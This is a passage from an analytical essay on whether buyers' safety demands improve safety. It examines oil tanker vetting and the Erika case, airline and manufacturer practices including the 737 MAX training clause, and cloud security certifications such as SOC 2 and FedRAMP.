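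But the appeal court ruled that Total did not have to pay damages. An international treaty directs claims for oil pollution to the shipowner and protects the charterer unless it acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably follow. The appeal court thought Total had only been negligent. On 25 September 2012 the Cour de cassation upheld the conviction, against the advice of its independent prosecutor, and overturned the ruling on damages. It held that Total had been reckless and so had lost the treaty's protection.

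Both decisions drew on what a proper check would have found. An English summary in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime law cases, reports the finding that Total would have discovered the Erika was unfit to sail the Atlantic in storms if it had followed its own vetting procedures and time limits. It would also have found that the ship's classification certificate had not been renewed for more than two months, and noticed other faults that pointed to more serious damage.

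A SIRE inspection alone might not have revealed all of this. MarineLink explained a few weeks after the sinking that SIRE reports at the time dealt with how a ship was run and did not pass or fail its structure. A former captain who spends a day on board sees very little of the steel inside the tanks. Vetting a ship also means checking its certificates, age and repair history, and in the Erika's case the papers alone gave reason for doubt.

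The ruling made careless vetting riskier, but it may also have made it risky to have demanding rules. The Institut Français de la Mer, a French maritime association that criticised the judgment, read it as finding Total reckless because the company had not followed its own rules for checking ships. The judges would have had less to compare a charterer's conduct with if it had no written rules. Lawyers for some Canadian chemical companies had the same worry about Responsible Care. Still, there were thousands of SIRE reports in 2022, so the ruling did not put oil companies off vetting.

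Total had less money at stake than the damage might suggest. The fine was trivial for an oil company, and victims received €129.7 million through the international compensation system, according to the IOPC Funds (2019), which run it. The Funds collect money from companies that receive oil by sea, in proportion to how much they receive. Careful and careless charterers therefore share much of the cost of a spill, which weakens each one's reason to check its ships. Total, RINA, the Funds and an insurer had also settled their claims against one another in 2011. The case added a public criminal conviction and the prospect that a reckless charterer would have to pay damages itself.

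### Did vetting reduce accidents?

Montenegro and Nylund cite figures from the tanker owners' pollution federation, ITOPF, showing that tanker accidents fell from about 78 a year in the 1970s to about six. Over roughly the same period, the amount of oil that tankers carried more than doubled. But accidents began falling well before SIRE started in 1993, so SIRE cannot explain the whole decline, and several other changes could account for much of the rest.

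Double hulls are one possible cause of the fall in spills. The Oil Pollution Act required new tankers trading in American waters to have two hulls and set deadlines for retiring single-hulled ones. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, followed with similar rules in 1992. If a double-hulled tanker runs aground gently, the outer hull may tear while the inner one keeps the oil in, so the number of spills would have fallen even if crews had been no more careful. Liability is another possible cause, because the Act gave shipowners a strong reason to avoid accidents in American waters whether or not a customer inspected their ships.

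Governments also began to inspect foreign ships in their ports more systematically. These port-state inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it. *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) combines more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values for five types of ship, and estimates that port-state inspections save an average of $70,000 to $190,000 in damage to ships, cargo and third parties. The median saving was only $20,000 to $45,000, which suggests that a minority of ships accounts for most of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships.

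*Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry* (Knapp, 2020) estimates that port-state inspections avert incident costs equal to 25% to 40% of the total value at risk worldwide. It also estimates that the costs averted fell by 6% to 11% in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of inspections.

These results concern inspections by governments, not by customers. They are good evidence that inspecting ships can prevent losses, which makes it more plausible that vetting does too. But the effects of the two kinds of inspection are hard to separate. Oil companies check a ship's port-state record when deciding whether to hire it, so an owner whose ship is detained may lose charters as well as time. Some of the benefit that Knapp and colleagues attribute to port-state inspections may therefore come from customers' hiring decisions. Government inspectors can also read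 SIRE reports, so some of the benefit of vetting may show up in the port-state figures.

More inspections aren't necessarily better. Grbić and colleagues cite the 2011 study as evidence that inspecting a ship too often can raise the chance of an accident. This is compatible with the average saving, because a first inspection could prevent a lot of damage even if a fourth in the same year prevents none.

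To measure the effect of vetting itself, researchers would need to compare similar ships that did and did not have to satisfy oil companies. They would also need to count engine failures, groundings and collisions as well as spills, because double hulls also reduce spills. The industry's records are not good enough for this. OCIMF's chairman, Nick Potter of Shell, admitted in the 2023 report that "we don't consistently collect safety incident data", and said there were signs that accident rates had risen in 2022. OCIMF elsewhere credits SIRE with reducing incidents, but it runs the scheme and gives no figures for the reduction.

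SIRE has probably prevented some accidents, because inspectors find faults and operators correct them, often to win the next charter. The number is unknown, and it would be a mistake to credit vetting with most of the fall in spills.

### Tankers that do not need the oil majors

The scheme influences only owners who want to work for companies that use it. Many tankers now carry Russian or Iranian oil under Western sanctions, and the large Western oil companies do not hire ships for this trade. This "shadow fleet" grew quickly after Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine. Many of the ships are old, and it is often unclear who owns or insures them.

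An owner in this trade would lose almost no business by ignoring SIRE. Its customers want their oil moved and may value secrecy, which an inspection report in a shared database would undermine. Sanctions have also taken some Russian companies out of the scheme. OCIMF removed Lukoil and a Gazprom subsidiary from its membership in March 2022.

The sanctioned trade also weakens SIRE's influence on owners who don't carry sanctioned oil themselves. An owner whose ageing tanker no longer satisfied the oil companies used to have to repair it, scrap it or accept poorer work. Now the owner can sell it to someone who will use it to carry sanctioned oil. If the worst ships leave this way, the average ship in the SIRE database looks better even though no ship has become safer.

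The people most exposed to a spill from these ships live along the coasts the ships pass, such as the Baltic coast. They aren't the ships' customers, so they have no contract to withhold. Their governments can inspect a foreign tanker that calls at one of their ports, but many of these ships sail past without stopping.

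## What have aviation's buyers obtained from manufacturers and airlines?

Airlines buy aircraft from manufacturers. Armed forces, mining companies and other airlines buy flights or seats from airlines. Airlines have persuaded manufacturers to build aircraft that break down less and are easier to maintain, which sometimes makes them safer too. But one large airline's demand for cheap pilot training worked against safety on the Boeing 737 MAX. Buyers of flights have acted more like oil companies do with tankers, because they inspect the operator and can refuse to fly with it.

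### How airlines help write the maintenance programme

A new airliner needs a maintenance programme approved by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, before American airlines can fly it. Airlines and the manufacturer write the programme together, using a method called MSG-3 that the American airlines' trade association publishes. *MSG-3* (1984), an early account of the method, explains that the work begins well before the first flight and ends before the first delivery.

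Airline and manufacturer specialists form working groups, each covering part of the aircraft. The manufacturer supplies data such as how long a component usually lasts, and its engineers explain the design. For each important part, the group asks what happens if it fails, whether the crew would notice, and whether the failure would threaten safety, disrupt flights or only cost money. If a backup pump fails, for example, nobody may know until the main pump fails too, so the group schedules a regular check. If a failure threatens safety and no maintenance task can prevent it, the manufacturer has to change the design. If a failure would merely cost money, the group adds a task only when the task is cheaper than the failure.

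A steering committee of airlines and manufacturers approves the results, and an FAA board reviews them and publishes the minimum programme. The board once consisted of government inspectors who approved the programme themselves, according to AviationPros' *MSG-3, The Intelligent Maintenance*, but it now works jointly with the industry. FAA observers attend the working groups, which avoids disputes later.

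Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference, gives the main purpose of MSG-3 as preserving the safety and reliability built into the aircraft, while SKYbrary's *Maintenance Steering Group-3 (MSG-3)* also lists avoiding unnecessary maintenance. Airlines gain from both, because they pay for the maintenance and for much of the loss if an aircraft crashes. They therefore have good reason to avoid doing too little maintenance or too much. MSG-3 is only partly a buyer-driven norm, because airlines contribute their knowledge of which parts break, but the FAA, not the threat of a lost order, makes the result binding.

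### What airlines asked for in the Boeing 777

Airlines had an earlier and broader say in the Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995. According to McKinzie (1996), who managed the 777 programme at United Airlines, an airline used to choose a configuration, wait about four years and collect the aircraft. In early 1990 Boeing instead invited eight airlines to three two-day meetings with its engineers. The airlines asked for a cabin wider than competitors', electronic checklists for pilots and sensors that would give fewer false warnings.

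United then ordered the aircraft after a 70-hour negotiation. Its head of operations wrote a one-page agreement by hand, and Boeing executives signed it. The agreement called for an aircraft on which everything worked, with the greatest appeal to passengers and, from its first day, the best dispatch reliability in the industry, meaning that technical faults would rarely delay a departure. United, British Airways, All Nippon Airways (ANA) and Japan Air Lines set up offices in Seattle and had full access to the design team, according to IEEE Spectrum (1995).

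These airlines contributed more than 300 design ideas. McKinzie recalls that they pressed Boeing's designers to make every part affordable, certifiable, durable, maintainable, reliable, removable and repairable. Safety is not on that list by name, although reliability overlaps with it and fewer false warnings help pilots trust the real ones. The airlines probably expected the FAA to ensure basic safety and used their influence on what it did not regulate.

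Airlines' commercial interests did support one demanding safety test. Regulators limit how far a twin-engine aircraft may fly from the nearest suitable airport, because it has only one engine left if the other fails. Airlines wanted to fly the 777 on ocean routes immediately, without first building up years of experience with it. Boeing and United therefore planned 1,000 test flights with almost no disruptions, to show that the aircraft and its maintenance were as mature as after two years in service. United flew 90 of them under simulated airline conditions.

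McKinzie, writing for Boeing's customer magazine, describes the project warmly. FlightGlobal spoke to ANA and found the collaboration less elegant than Boeing and British Airways made it sound.

### Terrain warnings before the law required them

Airlines have sometimes paid for safety equipment before regulators required it. In the 1970s the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warned pilots when they were about to fly into the ground. It measured the height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a mountain ahead. On 20 December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. The device sounded about 12 seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash.

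A team led by the engineer Don Bateman at AlliedSignal, now part of Honeywell, was already developing a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and can warn pilots much earlier. American, United and other large carriers began fitting it within about two years of the Cali crash. The FAA proposed a requirement in 1998, issued the rule in March 2000 and gave airlines until March 2005 to equip existing aircraft.

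The early adopters had a strong financial reason to install the equipment. An airline whose plane flies into a mountain loses the aircraft, faces lawsuits from the passengers' families and loses bookings, while the equipment costs little compared with an airliner. This fits the buyer's condition, since the airline bears much of the loss and can easily check that the device is there. The early adopters may also have expected a rule and preferred to fit the equipment on their own schedule. The rule still mattered because it covered the airlines that had not acted voluntarily.

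### Southwest's contract for the 737 MAX

In December 2011 Southwest Airlines became the first American customer for the 737 MAX, a new version of the 737 with larger engines. Southwest flew only 737s and wanted its pilots to move freely between the MAX and the previous model, the 737 NG. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which relied on a letter from Southwest, Boeing agreed to pay the airline $1 million for each MAX delivered if pilots could not move freely between the two models "due to any reason". Boeing would also cover training costs beyond ten hours if the FAA required longer training or sessions in a flight simulator. In another passage, quoted by AirInsight, the committee describes the clause as a price cut of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator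 training.

The clause put $1 million at risk on each MAX. That was less than 1% of the aircraft's $121 million list price, but about 7 to 8% of the $12 to $15 million that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing made on each one. The committee calculated Boeing's total exposure at nearly $400 million, which appears to include 115 aircraft that Southwest had only an option to buy. Without them, the total would be about $280 million.

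Airlines had practical reasons to avoid simulator training. As late as January 2020, Southwest had three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots, and American Airlines had one for the 4,200 pilots who flew its 737s. Training every pilot in them could take years. Boeing therefore aimed for what the FAA calls Level B training, which pilots can do on a computer. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee that this was a "design objective".

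That objective affected what Boeing put in the aircraft. In 2013 engineers proposed synthetic airspeed, a system already standard on Boeing's 787 that estimates an aircraft's speed from other data when the normal instruments fail. A Boeing technical pilot objected that it would probably jeopardise the directive to keep training at Level B. An engineer later complained that colleagues had raised the idea three times and managers had rejected it because of cost and training. The committee thought the system could have given the crew of the first MAX to crash another clue that a sensor had failed.

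The objective also affected how Boeing described the aircraft's new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically in some conditions. An internal Boeing email from June 2013, which the House committee made public, warned that drawing attention to MCAS as new could mean more certification work and pilot training. Boeing presented it as an addition to an existing system. In 2016 Boeing gave MCAS much more control over the aircraft, but the FAA officials who decided on pilot training did not learn of this until after the first crash. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, and called the result "catastrophic".

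Some FAA officials resisted. In a 2015 memo, the office that assessed training listed six other systems on the MAX that might require more training, and noted that manufacturers commonly ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. The FAA still approved Level B in August 2016, after deciding that Boeing had resolved its concerns.

Some foreign airlines considered simulator training anyway. In June 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote to one that there was "absolutely no reason" for it. In an internal message that month, a Boeing employee complained that Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, might want a simulator. The House committee found that the chief technical pilot had talked one customer out of requiring simulator training. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea after a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, killing all 189 people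 on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances in March 2019, killing 157.

Customers also lacked the information they would have needed to object. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing, disagreed. On most aircraft the warning did not work, because it depended on an optional display that the airline had not bought. Boeing knew this by August 2017 but didn't tell its customers, and a year later it gave Lion Air a manual that described the warning as working. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the warning critical to safety. Still, an airline that could not find out whether a standard feature worked was unlikely to discover a flaw in MCAS.

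The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its case against the Southwest clause is partly circumstantial. The emails about synthetic airspeed and MCAS mention the training goal but not the clause. The two heads of the MAX programme said they were largely unaware of the contract, and argued that making the MAX feel like the earlier 737 was a safety measure. That argument has some force, because a pilot may fly both in one day. Boeing also promised Level B training to its other customers, so the clause probably strengthened an aim that Boeing already had. Simulator sessions might not have prepared pilots for an MCAS failure if Boeing had kept downplaying the system.

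But the case does show that buyers can use their leverage to weaken safety as well as improve it. Southwest made a specific demand, attached a penalty and could easily see whether Boeing had met the demand. An effective safety requirement works the same way. The people who died in the crashes were flying with other airlines, which had bought an aircraft designed partly to limit training costs for customers like Southwest.

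### Airline inspectors after the door-plug failure

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. US investigators later found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. Alaska grounded its 65 MAX 9s, and the FAA grounded 171 in all, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft*. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Alaska and United both found loose parts on other MAX 9s.

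Alaska Airlines sent its audit team to review Boeing's quality controls and oversight of suppliers, and put more experienced staff on the 737 production line to check its own aircraft, according to The National's *Alaska Airlines to widen quality checks on Boeing 737 Max 9 planes* (2024). Gates's *Boeing to add more inspectors and let airlines oversee factory work* (2024) reports that Boeing and Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselage, agreed to let airlines' inspectors into their factories.

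This was less of a change than it sounds, because airlines have traditionally kept quality inspectors at manufacturers to follow the building of their aircraft, as AirInsight pointed out at the time. That practice did not stop an aircraft without its bolts from reaching Alaska Airlines. An inspector can easily fail to notice that bolts are missing behind a cabin wall, particularly if the factory has no proper record that anyone removed them.

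Alaska kept up the extra checks. Paddle Your Own Kanoo's *Alaska Airlines Says it Sends its Own Inspectors to Boeing’s 737MAX Factory* (2025) reports that a year later its inspectors were at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, five days a week. The airline also planned to send a team to Charleston to watch Boeing build 787s for Hawaiian Airlines, which Alaska had bought. AirlineGeeks' *Alaska Stations Inspectors at Boeing Facilities* reports that Alaska's head of audits described the visits as a "second set of eyes" in addition to the FAA's. Neither company has published how many faults the inspectors found, so their effect is hard to judge.

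Alaska could not credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere because its switching cost, meaning what a buyer loses by moving to another supplier, was too high. Airbus is the only other large maker of comparable aircraft, and it also has a long waiting list. Boeing had more than 6,200 commercial aircraft on order at the end of April 2026, and a new MAX customer would wait until the 2030s, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. An airline that cancelled would lose its place in the queue and might have to keep flying older aircraft, while Boeing could sell the delivery slot to another customer.

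Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in compensation in the first quarter of 2024. In March, news reports said that the heads of several large American airlines had asked to meet Boeing's directors without its chief executive, Dave Calhoun. A few days later, he announced that he would leave. The airlines may well have hastened his departure, but Boeing was also facing pressure from investors, Congress and the FAA.

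The FAA had the more direct control over production. It capped Boeing's MAX output at 38 aircraft a month until October 2025, when it raised the cap to 42. In May 2026 Boeing passed a review that let it move to 47, though it expected to need a few months to build at that rate consistently. It is aiming for 52 a month in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*.

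Customers can't be relied on to keep aircraft production at a safe speed, because airlines want their aircraft sooner. In June 2018, as Boeing was raising output from 47 to 52 aircraft a month, a senior manager at its Renton factory warned that exhausted employees were skipping established procedures. He recommended a temporary shutdown, but Boeing kept the line running. Boeing is now raising output toward 52 a month again, this time adding a fourth production line at another factory. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, says Renton alone could not reach 57 a month with the current safety and quality processes.

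### Military inspections after the Gander crash

On 12 December 1985 a chartered DC-8 operated by Arrow Air crashed just after leaving Gander, Newfoundland. It was taking American soldiers home from a peacekeeping mission in Egypt, and all 248 soldiers and eight crew members died. Five of the nine Canadian investigators thought ice on the wings had probably caused the crash, while the other four suspected a fire or explosion on board.

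The following year Congress passed a law that restricted which airlines the Department of Defense could charter to carry troops. An airline must have at least a year's experience of similar flying and pass a military safety evaluation, in addition to meeting the FAA's rules. The military sends a team to examine an airline's maintenance, training, and pilot hiring and scheduling before approving it, and again about every two years. Between these surveys, military inspectors check aircraft on the ground and sometimes ride in the cockpit. A review board can suspend an airline that falls short.

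The military vets airlines as a buyer, but Congress ordered it to do so. The military had its own reason to care about safety, since its soldiers were on board, but it took a disaster and a law to create the present system.

The department has considerable leverage over charter airlines, some of which depend heavily on its business. Airlines that enrol aircraft in the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, which the military can call on in a war or emergency, become eligible for peacetime contracts. To enrol, they have to pass the safety evaluation. An airline that failed would lose a steady customer, and other customers might notice.

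Approval does not guarantee safe flying, especially far from the airline's headquarters. In November 2004 a small transport aircraft flying under a military contract hit a mountain in Afghanistan, killing three soldiers and three crew members. Its operator, Presidential Airways, was an affiliate of the security company Blackwater. American accident investigators blamed the captain's choice of route and the company's failure to make crews follow proper procedures. They also criticised the FAA and the Department of Defense for inadequate oversight in Afghanistan.

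### Code-sharing and the IATA audit

Airlines also buy from one another. Under a code-share agreement, an airline sells seats on a partner's flight under its own flight number. Its customers may not realise that another company is operating the flight, and if the plane crashes, the seller's name appears in the news. This puts the seller in much the same position as a restaurant chain that serves another company's beef.

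In April 1999, after a series of fatal accidents, Korean Air lost a cargo aircraft in a crash in Shanghai. Delta Air Lines suspended its code-share agreement with the airline within days. Korean Air brought in a former Delta executive to reform its flight operations, and Delta resumed the agreement in 2002. Korean Air had one more fatal crash, in December 1999, and then none in the next two decades. Delta's decision probably helped, because it cost Korean Air sales and gave it a clear condition for getting them back. But Delta was only one source of pressure. The South Korean government had also punished the airline, and in 2001 the FAA downgraded its rating of the country's safety oversight.

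If every airline audits every partner, a popular partner has to answer the same questions repeatedly. In 2003 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' global trade body, introduced a common audit called the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors from approved organisations check an airline's management, flight operations, maintenance, cabin safety and other areas against a published standard. The airline must correct any breach of the mandatory standards before it can join the public register, and it must repeat the audit about every two years.

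IATA made IOSA registration a condition of membership and gave existing members until the end of 2008 to comply. That alone would be industry self-regulation, like Responsible Care. But many airlines also ask for an IOSA audit before agreeing to a code-share, and the large airline alliances require one, so an unregistered airline can lose sales as well as its membership.

The arrangement resembles the tanker scheme, except that the audited airline decides who may see its full IOSA report, whereas an oil company can obtain the report on any ship in the database. Partners usually have enough leverage to get the full report. A passenger can learn only that the airline is on the register.

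### The mining industry's standard for charter flights

Mining companies fly their workers to remote sites, often using small charter operators and short or unpaved runways. Each company used to send its own auditors with its own checklist, so an operator with several mining customers could face several different audits. In 2010 the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, worked with mining companies to introduce a common standard for these audits, the Basic Aviation Risk Standard (BARS).

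The standard lists ways that aircraft crash, such as running out of fuel or flying into terrain, and the precautions an operator should take against each. Approved auditing firms inspect the operators, and the participating companies share the results. This cuts the cost of checking, as the oil companies' shared reports do.

Mining companies have an unusually direct interest in these checks because the passengers are their own staff. In June 2010 a chartered aircraft crashed in the Republic of Congo, killing all 11 occupants, including the entire board of Sundance Resources, an Australian iron-ore company. An employer whose staff die in a crash also has to compensate their families, may be unable to replace them quickly and may struggle to recruit for a site that workers consider dangerous to reach. In most of the other cases, more of the harm would fall outside the buying company.

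### Do audited airlines have fewer accidents?

IATA publishes separate accident rates for airlines on the IOSA register and for other airlines. In 2018 registered airlines had about one accident per million flights, and other airlines had just over two. IATA reported a larger gap over the five years to 2018.

Much of that gap could exist even if the audit made no airline safer. Suppose that half of all airlines are well run and have one accident per million flights, while the other half have two. If only the well-run airlines join the register, because they can pass the audit easily, registered airlines will have half the accident rate of the others. Removing airlines that fail a later audit widens the gap, because it moves poor performers into the comparison group.

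Registered airlines also tend to differ from unregistered ones in ways unrelated to how careful they are. Many are large carriers with modern jets, based in countries with strong regulators and well-equipped airports. Unregistered airlines include more small operators that fly older or propeller-driven aircraft into difficult airports. A fair comparison would have to match airlines by aircraft, routes and country, much as the researchers who studied Responsible Care tried to match chemical plants.

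IATA's 2008 deadline offers a better test because it forced even reluctant members to take the audit. Researchers could compare late joiners' accident rates before and after registration with those of similar airlines that never joined. The main difficulty would be the small number of accidents, especially for charter operators. At two accidents per million flights, an operator that makes 5,000 flights a year would have one accident a century on average, so researchers could learn almost nothing from its own safety record about whether an audit had made it safer.

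## Did certification demanded by customers make cloud services and software more secure?

Customers can learn even less from a cloud supplier's safety record than from a small airline's, because a crash is obvious and a break-in can go unnoticed for months. Businesses that rent software and computing power over the internet therefore ask for an outside report on the supplier's security before they sign. A supplier without one struggles to sell to large companies or to the US government. Customers have clearly gotten suppliers to undergo audits, but the evidence that the audits made break-ins rarer is much weaker. In 2023, hackers read a cabinet member's email on a service that the government had already approved.

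Customers have good reason to demand security certification. If hackers break into a payroll provider and steal the bank details of its customers' staff, each customer has to warn its employees, answer to regulators and perhaps pay compensation. The employees suffer some of the harm, but the customer bears enough of it to care how the provider protects its data.

### What each check covers

American buyers most often ask for a SOC 2 report. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, sets the criteria, and an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls, the procedures that protect its systems and data. According to arc42's reference page *SOC 2*, the examination must cover security. The supplier can add other categories, such as availability (whether the service stays up).

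The report comes in two types. Suppose a supplier's policy is to close the accounts of departing employees within a day. For a Type I report, the auditor checks that the procedure is well designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, which most corporate buyers want, the auditor also checks when the supplier closed the accounts of people who left over a period, typically 6 to 12 months.

The supplier pays an accounting firm for a SOC 2 audit. The buyer receives a long report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, with the auditor's opinion, a description of the system, the tests and any failures. The report is technically an opinion, not a certificate, although many companies advertise it as a certificate. TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains that the auditor judges a supplier against the supplier's own stated objectives, so two companies with clean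 reports may have promised quite different things.

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, is better known outside the United States. A company lists its security risks, decides what to do about each, and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. A certification body paid by the company audits this system, issues a certificate that lasts three years, and returns each year for a shorter audit. The buyer gets this certificate, a page or two long, which names the certified part of the business, and can ask for the list of controls. Like ISO 14001, which Ford required of its suppliers, the standard covers how a company manages a problem but does not set a level of performance.

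The US government has its own scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). It compares a cloud service with a fixed list of controls from NIST, the US standards agency, and the list gets longer as the data gets more sensitive. The supplier hires an accredited assessor. Agencies then receive the supplier's security plan, the assessor's report, a schedule for fixing known weaknesses and a plan for continued monitoring. Each agency still decides for itself whether to use the service. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024), the White House budget office's instructions to agencies, states that an authorisation is not an endorsement.

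### One assessment for many customers

Without a shared report, each customer sends the supplier its own security questionnaire, and the questionnaires overlap heavily. Suppose a supplier has 400 business customers, and each questionnaire takes the supplier ten hours to answer and the customer five hours to check. The total is 6,000 hours. If one audit takes 1,000 hours and each customer needs two hours to read the report, the total falls to 1,800. The customers also get better information, because an outsider has tested the answers.

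Federal agencies had the same problem. *OMB Releases FedRAMP Policy Memo* (2011), the government's announcement of the scheme, said many agencies preferred to do their own security review even when another agency had already approved the same system. Under FedRAMP, an agency can reuse the security package from the earlier approval. By 2024 agencies had done so hundreds of times, for more than 300 cloud services, according to Young.

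Tanker inspections save money in the same way, but an oil company commissions them and picks the inspector, whereas the supplier does both for SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and FedRAMP.

### How the US government made its schemes compulsory for suppliers

FedRAMP began in December 2011 as an instruction to buyers. *Security Authorization of Information Systems in Cloud Computing Environments* (VanRoekel, 2011) required federal agencies to use the scheme whenever they bought cloud services and to write its requirements into their contracts. VanRoekel, the federal chief information officer, had no authority over cloud companies, but a company that wanted federal customers now had to go through the process. Services that agencies were already using had two years to comply once the scheme was running.

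The FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 put FedRAMP into law and requires agencies to presume that an existing assessment is good enough for data of the same sensitivity. An agency can ask for more only if it can show a need or finds the assessment seriously deficient. This presumption strengthens the incentive to get authorised, since one approval opens the whole federal market. It also makes a poor assessment more harmful, because other agencies will normally accept it.

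The Pentagon's scheme for its contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), took longer. It grew out of a 2010 executive order on sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of a weapon. By the end of 2017, contractors that handled such information had to meet 110 security requirements from NIST, but they assessed themselves. Government auditors later found that many fell short. In 2020 the Pentagon published a plan to have outside assessors certify contractors.

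Contractors objected to the cost, and in 2021 the Pentagon cut the five proposed levels to three and let more firms assess themselves. Tillipman (2026) says in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that industry pressure narrowed the scheme and slowed it for years. The contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7021, began to appear in new contracts in November 2025. Under the rule's timetable, most assessments in the first year are self-assessments, outside certification becomes common from November 2026, and nearly all relevant contracts include the clause in 2028.

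Tillipman sees a pattern in which federal security frameworks start as policy, become a practical condition of sale and end up in law or contract rules. She expects federal testing of AI models to follow the same path. Both schemes fit this pattern, but neither shows what an ordinary customer can do, because the government is a very large buyer that also writes the rules and can prosecute. A contractor that lies about its security may be sued under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from suppliers that defraud it. In December 2025 prosecutors announced charges against a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's compliance with FedRAMP. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge the company.

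FedRAMP has since shrunk. ProPublica found that the Trump administration's cost-cutting left it with about two dozen employees and a budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, while it approves services at a record pace. It is also moving to a redesigned process, FedRAMP 20x, which relies more on automated checks and less on written documents. Young's memo called for experts who could test suppliers' claims, but the agency that houses the programme now says that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies enough information, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. Many agencies don't have the staff to decide that themselves.

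### Do certified suppliers suffer fewer break-ins?

There is little good evidence on this. The British government, which requires a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts, says that organisations with the scheme's controls in place make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. The scheme covers simple precautions, such as installing updates promptly, which very likely prevent some attacks. But careful companies are more likely to get certified, so the figure may have the same weakness as IATA's accident rates for audited airlines.

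A convincing study would also have to be large. Suppose that 3% of uncertified suppliers have a serious break-in each year and certification cuts that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need to follow about 3,800 suppliers in each group for a year. The two groups would also have to be similar apart from the certificate, which is difficult to arrange when nearly every supplier that sells to big companies has one.

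The outcome is hard to measure too. A supplier that keeps detailed records of who opened which files will discover break-ins that a careless one misses, so certified suppliers could look worse because they detect more. King and Lenox had a similar worry about the emissions that chemical companies reported.

The audits probably improve security somewhat at young software companies. A start-up that needs a SOC 2 report to win its first large customer has to restrict access to customer data, keep logs and write down what it will do after an attack, perhaps years before it would otherwise have done so. The audits are more likely to prevent common mistakes than to stop a government's hackers.

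### Suppliers choose the scope and pay the auditor

A clean SOC 2 report may cover only part of a company. The accounting firm Baker Tilly explains that a SOC 2 examination can apply to the whole organisation, one division, one function or one type of information. A buyer might receive a clean report on a supplier's main product while the supplier stores the buyer's data in a newer product that no auditor has examined. Reports can also leave out subcontractors, such as the cloud company whose computers the supplier rents. Buyers can spot these gaps by reading the report's description of what it covers, but not by only asking whether the supplier "has SOC 2".

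Suppliers have a reason to prefer auditors that are cheap, quick and easily satisfied, and customers who only want to file the report won't object. The market for compliance software makes this worse. Several companies now sell tools that collect evidence automatically, introduce their clients to auditors, and compete on how fast a client can get its report.

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused one of these companies, Delve, of fabricating evidence, writing the auditors' conclusions itself and using audit firms that signed without checking (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). Inc. reports that Delve was valued at $300 million and that several clients, including the software company Lovable, said they were moving to competitors. Delve disputes the accusation and says that its reports look alike because the industry uses standard templates. Standard templates could explain identical wording,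 but they would not explain invented evidence, if the evidence was invented.

The accusation is unproven, and the writer's anonymity makes it harder to assess. Still, customers apparently needed a whistleblower to raise the question, since a buyer usually can't see how the auditor worked. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a note from the security advisory firm IANS, warns that if the reports are flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the liability. That risk gives buyers a reason to look more closely at who signed a report.

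FedRAMP accredits its assessors, which should make this kind of abuse harder, but the supplier still hires and pays them. ProPublica found that FedRAMP encouraged assessors to share privately any concerns they were unwilling to put in an official report. This brought out problems that officials might not have heard about otherwise, but FedRAMP was in effect admitting that assessors might not be candid in front of their clients.

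### How the Air Force got safer settings for Windows

In the early 2000s the US Air Force bought Microsoft's software through dozens of separate contracts, and its bases set up their computers in different ways. Many of the computers had insecure settings. Security updates were also slow to install, because administrators had to make sure each one would not break any of the many versions in use.

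The Air Force's chief information officer, John Gilligan, combined the contracts and asked Microsoft to supply Windows with one standard set of secure settings. Microsoft agreed in 2004. The National Security Agency and other government bodies helped choose the settings, which the Air Force then used on roughly half a million computers. Officials expected to save about $100 million on the new contracts, and later said that updates that had taken weeks now took days. These are the buyer's own figures, but the faster updates are plausible because administrators had to test each update on only one configuration.

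Meeting the demand cost Microsoft little because Windows already had the settings, and the company mostly had to agree on which ones to switch on and support the result. The Air Force placed a large order and could easily check whether a computer arrived with the right configuration. It also saved money on maintenance, so it had a reason to insist even if no attack ever came. Once the contracts were combined, Microsoft was negotiating with one large customer instead of dozens of smaller ones.

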